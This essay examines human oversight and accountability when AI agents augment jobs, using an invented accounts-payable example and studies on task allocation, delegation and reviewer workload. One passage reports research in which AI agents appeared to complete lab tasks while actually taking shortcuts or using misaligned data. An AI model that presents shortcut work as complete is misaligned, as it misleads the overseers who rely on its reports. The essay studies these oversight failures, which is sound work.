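# Human oversight and accountability when AI amplifies existing jobs

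## Augmentation, oversight and accountability: the basic terms

When AI software takes over part of a job, the job usually survives, but its holder spends less time doing the work and more time checking what the software produces, and still answers for the result. Economists study which parts of the work move to the software. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, study how well people do the checking, and lawyers and ethicists argue over who should answer when it fails. Employers and lawmakers depend heavily on this human oversight, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the safeguard on which every regulatory regime relies.

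### An invoice desk with an agent

In an invented but ordinary example, an accounts-payable manager runs the desk that pays a manufacturer's suppliers. About 400 invoices arrive each week. Until last year, she and her clerks opened each one, typed the supplier, amount and bank details into the accounting system, looked up the purchase order (the company's record of what it had ordered and at what price), confirmed that the goods had arrived, and approved the payment. Now the company has an AI agent, an AI system that carries out several steps and takes actions in other software as well as returning text. The agent reads the invoices, matches each to an order and drafts an approval, which the manager signs.

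The agent now does the reading, matching and drafting. The manager still decides whom to pay first when cash is short, argues with the supplier who billed for 500 brackets and delivered 450, and answers the auditors' questions about what was paid. She also has new work. She checks the agent's drafts, which is a different activity from doing the matching herself. She handles the invoices the agent could not match, which are mostly awkward because the agent clears the easy ones. When a payment goes wrong, she has to explain an error in work she did not do.

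Her role, meaning a job with its duties and authority, may have the same title and description as before. But her tasks, the single pieces of work within the role, have changed. For several of them she is now a reviewer, the employee who checks, corrects or approves what an AI system produced.

### Augmentation and automation

Augmentation means that AI does part of a task or advises on it, and a person still completes or approves the work. Automation means that AI completes a task and no person approves the individual result. The distinction does not depend on how much of the work the AI does. If an agent does 99 percent of the work on an invoice and a person really approves that invoice, it is still augmentation.

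In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between augmentation and automation in an economic model of how firms divide work between people and AI. Their example is a data scientist whose job has five steps: define the business question, find the data, build the analysis, draft a report and present the findings. In one arrangement, the data scientist does the first and last steps by hand and asks an AI system for the report. The system finds the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report, which the data scientist then checks. Drafting counts as augmented because a person verifies the draft. Finding the data and building the analysis count as automated because their output goes to the next step without anyone checking it. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a chain.

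At the invoice desk, what the manager checks determines which tasks are augmented and which are automated. If she reads only the drafted approval, drafting is augmented, while reading and matching are automated. If she opens the invoice and the order behind every draft, all three tasks are augmented. The software and the organisation chart are the same in both cases, and everyone at the company would say that she "approves the invoices". Either way, her role combines manual, augmented and quite possibly automated work, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI has augmented or automated "her job".

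Chains also give firms a reason to check less often. Demirer and colleagues point out that verifying a report takes the same effort whether AI did only the drafting or the analysis as well, though the AI is less likely to have got everything right when it did both. A firm that adds a step to the chain saves one check, but nobody then reviews the work at that point.

### How common the arrangement is

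*The state of AI in 2026*, the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue say their organisation is scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. These figures are based on what respondents said about their employers in an online questionnaire in May and June 2026, and many of those respondents are not closely involved in reviewing AI output. Of the 1,490 who described their own experience of using AI at work, 654 were top executives and 195 were individual contributors, the staff below the managers.

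The US Census Bureau surveys businesses directly and gets lower numbers. Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, gives the bureau's count for the end of July 2026 as 22 percent of US businesses using AI, four percentage points more than at the start of the year. That means any AI in any business function, so a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a manufacturer with an agent in its payment system. (Comparisons with older figures are risky. Before November 2025, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services.)

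Augmentation seems to be the usual pattern. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a supplement to the Census survey, run from November 2025 to February 2026, and found that 66 percent of firms using AI use it solely to augment tasks, while 91 percent use it to augment at least some. These figures call for caution because only about 10 percent of the businesses the bureau contacted replied. Tran also reports from a February Census survey that about half of AI-using businesses appeared not to use it for any task on the list, so the 66 percent may describe only the firms that named one. Nor does an answer of "augment" show whether an employee checks the output.

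The survey counts each firm equally, and most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of firms were using AI around the turn of the year, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. It also found that workers at some firms that had not formally adopted AI were using it for their tasks. At those firms, the worker may be the only person who knows there is AI output to check.

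### Approving, monitoring and auditing

A person can review the agent's work at several points. The manager can approve each result with her signature before it takes effect. She can also let payments go out automatically, monitor them, and step in when something looks wrong. Or someone, more often an internal auditor than the manager, can check fifty of last month's payments against the paperwork.

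The field's shorthand for this is not entirely settled. A human who approves each result is "in the loop", while one who monitors the system is "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of a system that people reviewed periodically, instead treats periodic review as delayed on-the-loop oversight. For the invoice desk, the timing of the review matters more than its label, because a payment is hard to reverse.

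Each of these methods has drawbacks. Approving every result is the strongest control but also the slowest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that it becomes rubber-stamping as volume grows. Someone monitoring a stream needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones, such as a supplier's first invoice in a new currency, which is probably fine. Review after the fact can handle large volumes but finds individual harm late. The same work proposes layering the methods by stakes. The company might have the manager sign everything above £10,000, monitor the rest, and have an auditor check a sample of both. Even then, an agent that plans and acts over a long task takes far too many actions for anyone to approve each one, so the manager approves the draft at the end.

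Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that signing off on a payment does not by itself count as oversight. The person who signs is a human in the loop, a necessary link in the process, because no payment leaves without the signature. An overseer, on their account, stands outside the normal process and can change or stop it without taking part in every decision. A process can therefore have a human in the loop but no meaningful oversight, if that person does little more than approve whatever arrives.

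In practice the same person often does both. Developers build agents to ask their users for approval, which blurs the line between user and overseer, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) breaks oversight down into monitoring, deciding and intervening. It gives the example of a radiologist who works with a diagnostic system, overrides its wrong outputs, and reports the pattern of errors to people who can deal with the cause. The invoice manager seems to be in the same position. She can oversee the agent as well as sign, but her signature is poor evidence of oversight.

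Human oversight is a person's real ability to understand, question, correct and stop an AI system's work. Oversight is nominal when a person is formally in charge of approving the work but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose a fraudster sends the company an invoice that copies a real supplier's except for the bank account. The agent reads the new account number, finds that the amount and the order agree, and drafts an approval. The manager's screen shows the supplier, the amount, the order number and a green tick, but not the account number. She signs, £18,400 goes to the fraudster, and a month later the real supplier asks where its money is.

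Responsibility is the duty to get a piece of work right, and several people shared it in this case. The manager was responsible for approvals. The project lead who set up the agent was responsible for the choice to take bank details from the invoice rather than the company's supplier records. The firm that sold the agent may have had a duty to warn against that setting.

Accountability is the duty to explain a result to someone who can impose consequences. The manager must explain the result to the finance director, who can discipline her, and the finance director must explain it to the board. The agent is not accountable in this sense because no one can meaningfully dismiss or penalize it, though it can produce a log that may help a good deal in explaining the result.

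Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm. The company will usually still owe the real supplier £18,400, since paying a stranger does not settle the debt. It may try to recover the money from the bank, an insurer or the vendor, and its chances depend on the contracts and the country. The manager may well pay nothing, but she could still lose her job. That would be a consequence of her accountability, even if no court found her liable.

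In this case the project lead had the most control over the error, the manager has to explain it, and the company bears the loss. Companies routinely divide these burdens on purpose, often for good reasons. For example, few people would take the manager's job if every mistaken payment came out of her salary. An accountability gap opens when this division goes wrong, leaving a mismatch between who controlled a result, who others think is responsible for it, and who can be made to answer for it.

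### The common argument

Asked whether the invoice system is safe, the company will probably reply that a competent person checks every payment. People seldom spell that reply out. At full length it needs something like these premises:

1. The right tasks went to AI.
2. The reviewer has the information and the authority to intervene.
3. The reviewer notices errors.
4. The reviewer has reason to look for them.
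5. Blame falls on those who had control.
6. The reviewer stays competent.
7. What staff learn reaches people who can change the system.

Therefore the work is safe, and someone answers for it.

The argument is reasonable. If all seven premises hold, the conclusion more or less follows, at least on an ordinary standard of "safe" that allows for the odd mistake. But the premises matter in different ways. The choice of tasks determines how many errors reach the reviewer. To catch an error, she then needs information, attention and a reason to look, all before the payment leaves, so the shortfalls multiply. In an invented example with numbers generous to the company, the screen shows what the manager needs for 90 percent of errors, she looks properly at 80 percent of those, and she notices 70 percent of the ones she looks at. She then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about half. Competence and feedback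 affect whether the argument will still hold in two years. Fair blame mainly supports the second half of the conclusion, because a company can name someone as responsible for every payment and still name the wrong person for the one that matters.

The fraudulent invoice challenges all seven premises. Someone gave the agent the job of picking up bank details, which perhaps should have stayed with a person who phones the supplier (1). The screen left out the account number, so the manager had nothing to object to (2). Even with the number, she would have had to spot one change among 400 drafts, nearly all of them correct (3), in a week when the company was judging her on how fast she paid suppliers (4). Her name is on the approval and the project lead's is not, so an angry finance director will probably look to her first (5). A clerk who joined after the agent was introduced has never typed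 in a supplier's details and does not know that a sudden change of bank is a classic warning sign (6). An older colleague noticed weeks ago that the agent overwrites bank details and mentioned it over lunch, but did not know whom else to tell (7).

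## Deciding which tasks AI assists, takes over or leaves alone

At the invoice desk, someone decided that the agent should take suppliers' bank details from the invoices, and that decision cost the company £18,400. The common argument for human oversight starts from the premise that AI was given the right tasks. When a company tests that premise, asking which cases to hand over is usually more useful than asking whether the AI system is good enough at each task. A system that does well on average may do much better on some cases than on others, and so may the people who check it.

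### Sorting cases by confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) gives a method for answering that question for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an invoice is fit to pay. The AI system has to give each case a calibrated probability, x, so that 80 percent of the invoices with a score of 0.8 are fit to pay. A company that knows how its past cases turned out can correct scores that are too high or too low.

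The company then does the following:

1. It shows people the AI's probability, lets them decide, and records how often they are right at each value of x. This accuracy is V(x).
2. It works out how often the AI would be right alone. At x = 0.8, answering "yes" is right 80 percent of the time. At x = 0.1, answering "no" is right 90 percent of the time. The AI's accuracy is therefore x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.
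3. It automates the cases where the AI alone is more accurate than V(x), and sends the rest to people.
4. It decides whether to show people the prediction on the cases they get. If the graph of V(x) is convex, meaning that it curves upward like a valley, showing the exact probability is best.

Here is an invented example for a week of 400 invoices, with far more bad ones than a real desk would see.

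| AI's probability that the invoice is fit to pay | Invoices | AI alone gets right | Staff who see the probability get right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 190 | 184 | AI |
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 85 | Staff |
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 40 | Staff |
| 0.10 | 50 | 45 | 42 | AI |

Of 400 invoices, the AI alone gets 345 right, and staff who see its probability on every invoice get 351 right. The number right rises to 360 if the company automates 250 invoices and gives staff the other 150.

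Suppose staff would get 124 of their 150 invoices right without seeing the AI's prediction, and 125 with it. Showing them the prediction then adds one correct invoice a week, and nearly all the benefit comes from the sorting.

Staff can do worse than the prediction on their screen, even though they could copy it, because they sometimes overrule it when they shouldn't. The method uses people's measured accuracy, which already reflects any biases and laziness, so it doesn't require a theory of why they overrule predictions.

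### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tried the method on people from the United States recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants judged whether statements written from Wikipedia pages were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at $20. The predictions came from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, without internet access. In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each while seeing the AI's probability, which gave the researchers V(x). In September, a new group made 80,000 judgements, with each person judging eight statements under each of five arrangements.

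People did best, relative to the AI, where it was unsure. When the AI gave a statement a probability of 0.5, its guess could be no better than chance, while people were right 62 percent of the time. When the probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better to copy the AI. The best arrangement therefore automated those statements and sent the rest to people.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
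|---|---|
| People decide everything, with no prediction | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals (roughly "likely false", "uncertain", "likely true") | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with no prediction | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the AI's probability | 74.9% |

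The best arrangement beat AI-assisted people by 2.6 percentage points and the AI alone by 1.6, so including people helped. But giving them AI assistance on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. That makes sense, because a fact-checker learns little from a probability near one half.

On the confident cases, the main problem was that participants trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16 percent were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Professionals may differ from these amateurs. The researchers note that radiologists in an earlier study gave too little weight to the AI but were not overconfident in their own readings.

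The same V(x) also allows an estimate for a newer AI system without a new experiment, provided that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever system produced it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier OpenAI model of mid-2026, was right about 86.4 percent of the statements when it had web access. The best arrangement would still send 13.9 percent of them to people, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, but it would gain only 0.4 points by doing so. If people decided every statement with Sol's probability in view, accuracy would fall to about 83.0 percent. In other words, a rule that a person must decide every case would add errors. (Even Sol's figure may be too low. The researchers looked into 20 of its apparent mistakes and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.)

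I would be wrong to carry these numbers straight over to an invoice desk.

The participants were amateurs judging neutral facts, every mistake counted the same, and nobody was trying to fool the AI. That last difference matters a lot for payments, because a calibrated score describes the average of past cases. If a fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice, the fake looks genuine, so it may well get a high score and end up among the invoices the company no longer checks. The company would have to keep checking a sample of those invoices to discover that the scores were no longer reliable.

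### Whether people and AI do better together

Other experiments have had similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The same researchers' 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the two.

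Results vary with which partner is stronger and with the type of task. In the 2024 data, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 when the person was stronger and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which working with the AI raised the person's accuracy from 55 to 69 percent, but the AI alone reached 73 percent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the 2024 analysis found losses in decision tasks, gains in content creation, and no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

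The newer figure of 0.35 warrants some caution. It comes from only 171 of the results, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers audited just 30 papers at each stage. The benchmark is also demanding, because it uses whichever performer turned out better, while a company has to choose before seeing the results.

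Still, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the fact-checking experiment, where dividing the cases between people and AI helped more than sharing them.

### Why workers delegate all at once

Staff may not follow their company's division of work, even if it is sensible. A clerk with an AI system can do a task herself, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI and approve the result unchecked. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice for a worker who has no biases and weighs her effort against the results.

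Doing a task by hand takes a worker effort. Delegating it to an AI takes almost none, but checking the result takes effort, and more of it the more closely she looks. When she finds an error, she also has to redo the task herself. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, the worker is right with probability w, and she catches a share c of the AI's errors. A delegated task then comes out right with probability p + (1 − p) × c × w.

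The model's default numbers show how a jump happens. A correct result is worth 8 to the worker and a failure is worth −6. She gets 75 percent of tasks right by hand, and the AI gets 65 percent right. Suppose she is also too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. Unchecked delegation is then worth 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 to her, and manual work is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 4.5, minus her effort. If her effort amounts to 1.3, manual work is worth 3.2 and she does the task herself. If she is a little slower and it amounts to 1.5, manual work is worth 3.0 and she delegates. The same comparison holds for every similar task, so a small difference in speed takes her from delegating nothing to delegating everything, and her success rate drops from 75 to 65 percent.

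Improving the AI system can also lower accuracy. If its success rate rises from 65 to 67 percent, unchecked delegation is worth 3.38, and the faster worker starts delegating too. The share of her tasks done correctly then falls from 75 to 67 percent.

Getting better at checking can also cause a jump. At some point, checked delegation overtakes manual work and the worker switches completely, perhaps while she still misses most of the AI's errors. With the default numbers, a fairly fast worker can switch when she would catch only about 35 percent of them, and her success rate then slips from 75 to 74 percent. As her checking improves further, her results overtake what she achieved by hand. (The move from unchecked to checked delegation is gentler, because checking starts near zero and grows as it becomes more worthwhile.)

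The employer minds these switches more than the worker does, since it has more at stake in the result and bears less of the effort. In the model, rewarding checks that the employer can observe reduces the harm, though paying for attention has problems of its own. The switches are abrupt partly because the model assumes that delegating the hundredth task is no more burdensome than delegating the first. When Huang and colleagues make heavy delegation increasingly burdensome, the change becomes gradual, but some workers still delegate too much.

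Little evidence supports the model so far. Its worked example uses data on one clinician, who fully matched the experts on 17 of 38 cases without AI and 15 with it, while the AI alone matched them on 14. The clinician took about two-thirds as long with AI as without it. These results fit the pattern the model describes, but 38 cases from one person can only illustrate it.

### Who should have the last word

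A worker's effort may also depend on whether her opinion affects the decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm in which an employee and an AI system can each find out which option is best. The firm gives one of them the final decision, and the employee then chooses how hard to look for the best option.

A worker looks harder when she, rather than the AI, has the final decision. Her findings then always matter, and the AI's answer is a fallback for when she finds nothing. When the AI has the final decision, her findings matter only if it has found nothing. In both cases, she looks less hard as the AI gets better.

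In an invented example that uses the model's formulas, the AI finds the best option 60 percent of the time. To the firm, its own favourite option is worth 1 and the employee's is worth 0.9. The employee gets half as much from the firm's favourite as from her own. With plausible effort costs, she finds the answer 56 percent of the time if she decides and 32 percent if the AI decides. The firm can expect 0.77 if she decides. If the AI decides, the firm can expect about 0.72, roughly what it would get without AI. But if her favourite were worth 0.6 or less to the firm, the AI should decide, no matter how hard she would work.

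Athey and colleagues reach the strange conclusion that a firm may want a less reliable AI system than it could have, or one whose suggestions the employee dislikes, because either would keep the employee putting in effort. Few managers will want to try this, and the fact-checking experiment gives them little reason to. Participants put in roughly a tenth less effort when they could see the AI's probability, but the quality of their own information barely declined. Effort may fall further in other settings, since Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI predictions reduced it by nearly 40 percent.

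### Grounds other than accuracy

Counting the cost of each mistake can reverse a decision based on accuracy alone. In the invented invoice table, the AI was more accurate than staff on the 200 invoices with a score of 0.95. It approved them all, including 10 that should not have been paid. Staff made 16 mistakes, but suppose that 4 were bad payments and 12 were good invoices that they held up. If a bad payment costs £2,000 and a delay costs £40, the AI's mistakes cost £20,000 and the staff's cost £8,480. Staff should keep those invoices if checking all 200 costs less than the £11,520 difference. The method of Agarwal and colleagues can include these costs if the company measures V(x) in pounds instead of correct answers.

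Whether a mistake can be reversed depends partly on how the process is designed. If the company held each payment for a day and phoned any supplier whose account number had changed, it could stop many bad payments in time and then safely automate more of the work. The delay helps only if someone finds the mistake before the payment goes out.

Some people are also owed an explanation, sometimes by law. A supplier whose invoice the company refuses wants to know what is wrong with it, and he can't learn that from a score of 0.1, however well calibrated. A person can give him reasons only if she has looked at the invoice and formed a view, rather than just copying the score.

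Legitimacy is harder to measure. People may accept a dismissal or a parole decision only from another person who can answer for it, even if an AI system would make fewer mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this kind of preference. In their results, requiring a person to decide every statement lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o, and would lower it by an estimated 3.7 points with Sol. That loss might be justified for parole decisions but not for purchase orders.

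### What workers would hand over

Workers have views on which tasks AI should assist with, take over or leave alone, and they know details of those tasks that a project lead may not. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed US workers about the tasks in their own occupations. Their reasons for wanting automation suggested that they mainly hoped to get rid of low-value or burdensome work. But 28.0 percent expressed fears, concerns or other negative feelings when asked how they envisioned using AI in their daily work.

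Workers have concerns besides accuracy. A questionnaire in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) lists possible reasons for keeping a person involved, including high-stakes decisions that workers would like to control and ethical or sensitive matters. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) lets respondents answer that a task feels too personal to automate.

These preferences are good evidence about which work is tedious or meaningful, but weaker evidence about whether people or AI do it better. The overconfident fact-checkers might well have wanted to keep the cases they got wrong. Tedious work can also be useful, as typing in account numbers was for the older clerks at the invoice desk, and losing any skill it builds is a drawback of delegating it.

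### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, handed a large part of its customer service to AI and later began recruiting people for that work again. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, which it described as the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered.

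*Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026), an article on a Polish telecoms site, reports that Klarna found it still needed experts for complicated cases. The title, which means "Klarna dismissed 700 workers", goes further than Klarna's announcement, which estimated that its assistant did the work of 700 people.

If complicated cases were the problem, it would have helped to let the assistant answer questions about delivery dates and send disputed debts to people. The assistant handled two-thirds of chats, but that figure doesn't show how well it dealt with, say, a customer who didn't recognise a debt. The reversal could also have been about legitimacy, if customers wanted to be able to reach a person even when the assistant was right. Separating the two explanations would require results for each kind of case, with and without a person.

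Klarna is still developing AI products. In November 2026, its *From returns to restaurant bookings* announced a personal assistant, then live with a small group of users, that files customers' receipts and drafts their email replies for approval. Because the assistant is for customers, it reveals little about who staffs the service desk. Requiring approval for emails but not for filing is sensible, though, because a customer can move a misfiled receipt but can't take back a sent email.

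### An order of questions for classifying a task

The evidence suggests asking about a task in roughly this order, since an early answer can settle the matter or change the later ones.

1. Does anyone have a claim to a human decision, either in law or because they could not reasonably accept another kind? If so, AI should at most assist, and the person needs time to form her own view. At the invoice desk, this might cover a serious dispute with a supplier.
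2. What does each kind of mistake cost, and can someone undo it in time? If the answer is worrying, try changing the process before choosing who does the task. A one-day hold on payments to new accounts is cheaper than a clerk who rereads everything.
3. Does the company know how past cases turned out? If it doesn't, it can't calibrate the AI's scores or measure its staff. People should keep the decision while the AI runs alongside them and the company collects results.
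4. At each level of confidence, whose mistakes cost less: the AI's alone, or those of a person who sees its prediction? Automate where the AI's cost less, after counting the price of the person's time, and keep checking a sample.
5. Does the AI's output help people with the cases that remain? If it adds nothing, they can work without it.
6. Will the reviewer find it worthwhile to check? If a proper check takes nearly as long as the task and nobody can tell whether she did it, the company should expect unread signatures. It should then treat the task as automated and ask whether it would accept that.
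7. Has the AI system changed? If so, start again, even if the new version is better, because a clerk who did the work by hand last month may now be signing whatever it produces.

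## What a person needs in order to oversee AI

The second premise of the common argument is that the reviewer has both the information and the authority to intervene. The manager who approved the fraudulent invoice had the authority to refuse it, but the company hadn't given her the information she needed. Her screen left out the account number, so she had no reason to refuse.

### Four conditions

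Information and authority may not be enough either. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and ask when a person can reliably do that. Their answer is that she needs all of the following:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what she can do about it.
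- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the job.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

At the invoice desk, causal power means the reject button stops the payment. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The manager's reject button would be a pseudo-option if the agent drafted the same approval again the next morning and it went through in another clerk's queue.

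For epistemic access, she needs to see the account number on the invoice next to the one in the supplier records, and to know that a sudden change of bank can be a sign of fraud. She only needs to know enough to recognise the risk and act on it, so she doesn't need to know how the agent reads a scanned page.

Self-control depends partly on how much time the invoice manager has. If the company gives her five hours a week for 400 drafts, she has 45 seconds for each, and few people could concentrate at that pace for long. She may also be honest and still have the wrong intentions for an overseer. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct the unfairness of the system that ranks them. The invoice manager has a similar conflict if her boss judges her on how fast she pays suppliers.

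The first three conditions are also what Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility. An overseer without them is ineffective and, on this account, not morally responsible for what gets through. People in that position seem to feel similarly. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants who had one.

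All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. That makes sense because a factory robot and a university admissions system need different kinds of control, but it also allows an employer to claim that 45 seconds is enough.

### From conditions to questions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* builds on the four conditions and turns them into questions a company could ask about a particular screen or work schedule. The questions about monitoring are whether the overseer has the right information, can detect it and interprets it correctly. The questions about intervention are whether she is able to act and whether the action is feasible in the circumstances.

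Dividing epistemic access this way is useful because the failures need different repairs. If the account number is missing, someone has to add it to the screen. If it appears in small grey type under the invoice total, someone has to redesign the screen. If a clerk sees that the number has changed and assumes the supplier has switched banks, she needs training, and a redesign won't help much.

The two frameworks differ more over what counts as success. Sterz and colleagues look at whether the overseer meets the conditions, while *Keeping an Eye on AI* looks at whether oversight has made harm less likely or less severe. Even if the manager had power, knowledge, attention and good intentions, the company could still lose money to a fraudster's invoice that looked right in every respect. She would have done her job, but the company would need some other protection.

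*Keeping an Eye on AI* also divides oversight among several people. The manager corrects one invoice, the project lead changes where the agent gets its bank details, and a compliance officer can insist on that change if the project lead doesn't make it. This helps only if each person knows which part is theirs. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two officially appointed overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

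AI agents make the information harder to provide, because the agent also chooses how to do the work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Similarly, the manager can see from the green tick that the agent found a match, but not what it compared. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

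### Three positions for the AI

A worker's power to change the outcome depends on where the company has placed the AI in the decision. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States who had each used an AI or other decision-support system at work for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and five worked in what the researchers call management, which included a recruiting director, a supply-chain analyst and two crew members at a chain whose scheduling system assigned their work. The interviews lasted about 90 minutes, and each worker demonstrated the system at their workplace. The researchers then compared who made the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences.

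They found three arrangements, which they call assistant, arbiter and manager. The last column of this table adds an invented example of each for the invoice desk.

| Position of the AI | Worker's real authority | At the invoice desk |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant: it advises | She decides, and overruling the AI is a normal part of her work | The agent suggests a match and the manager approves or refuses it |
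| Arbiter: it decides | She explains the decision but has little or no way to change it | The agent refuses an invoice and a clerk phones the supplier with the news |
| Manager: it sets the expected course of action | She may depart from it, but has to defend doing so | The agent ranks the suppliers to pay first and the manager must justify any other order |

A single explanation screen would be unlikely to serve the doctors, bank staff and crew members, because they wanted different kinds of help. For the doctors, the AI was an assistant. They made the final decision and wanted help checking its suggestion against their own judgement. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when a scan differed from the ones it had learned from. For the bank staff, the AI was an arbiter, and they wanted an explanation that a customer could use, such as what to change before applying again. The crew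 members wanted to understand patterns, such as why the system kept sending the same colleague to the same station.

Sixteen interviews are enough to show that these arrangements exist, but not how common they are. Each arrangement appeared in only one of the three fields, so some of the differences may come from medicine or banking rather than from the position of the AI. A bank could let its loan officers overrule the system.

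### Oversight as a job

Even a reviewer with full authority has to spend hours checking the AI's work. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied what that is like in four workshops, each with three people experienced at grading work in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer, and later designed a better interface on paper.

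Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that this saved no effort and that they could not finish. One said the layout had sent her back to her old grading habits, although she knew her job was to oversee the AI. The workload therefore came partly from confusion about the role. Some felt so responsible for every mark that they would have continued in their free time.

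Variety also mattered, because checking simple answers was boring and made some participants feel useless, while odd or borderline answers held their interest. One participant looked for points the AI had wrongly awarded and felt bad about taking them away from students. Another looked for students the AI had wrongly failed and found the work more satisfying.

Autonomy had mixed effects. The participants liked choosing which answers to check, but they found the freedom frustrating when they didn't know what their job was. Autonomy can also lead to poor oversight. Some groups considered checking the easiest or most enjoyable answers first, which is a bad way to find errors. Searching for wrongly failed students was more satisfying, but it would miss students who passed by mistake.

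Several groups designed their interfaces to keep people from slipping back into grading. Two removed the accept-or-reject decision for individual tests and left a single button for finishing the task. One of these also separated finding errors from fixing them. All four groups wanted to sort or group the answers to concentrate on the important ones. Nobody tested whether people would catch more errors with these designs, and a workshop with 12 people can't show what the work is like over a year.

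The missing button would also be awkward at the invoice desk, where somebody has to release the money. The company could let the manager release ordinary payments in a batch and examine only the unusual ones. This might improve the manager's job, and perhaps the oversight, but the company should then admit that it has automated the ordinary payments.

### The claims doctor

A real dispute over batch approval concerns PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a claims system used by Cigna, a large American health insurer. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong published an investigation of it with ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023. According to Becker's summary, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, the investigation found that Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and could do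 so without opening a patient's file. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit".

Cigna disputes this account. It told the reporters that their work was "biased and incomplete", that the system speeds up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company later told a court that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it.

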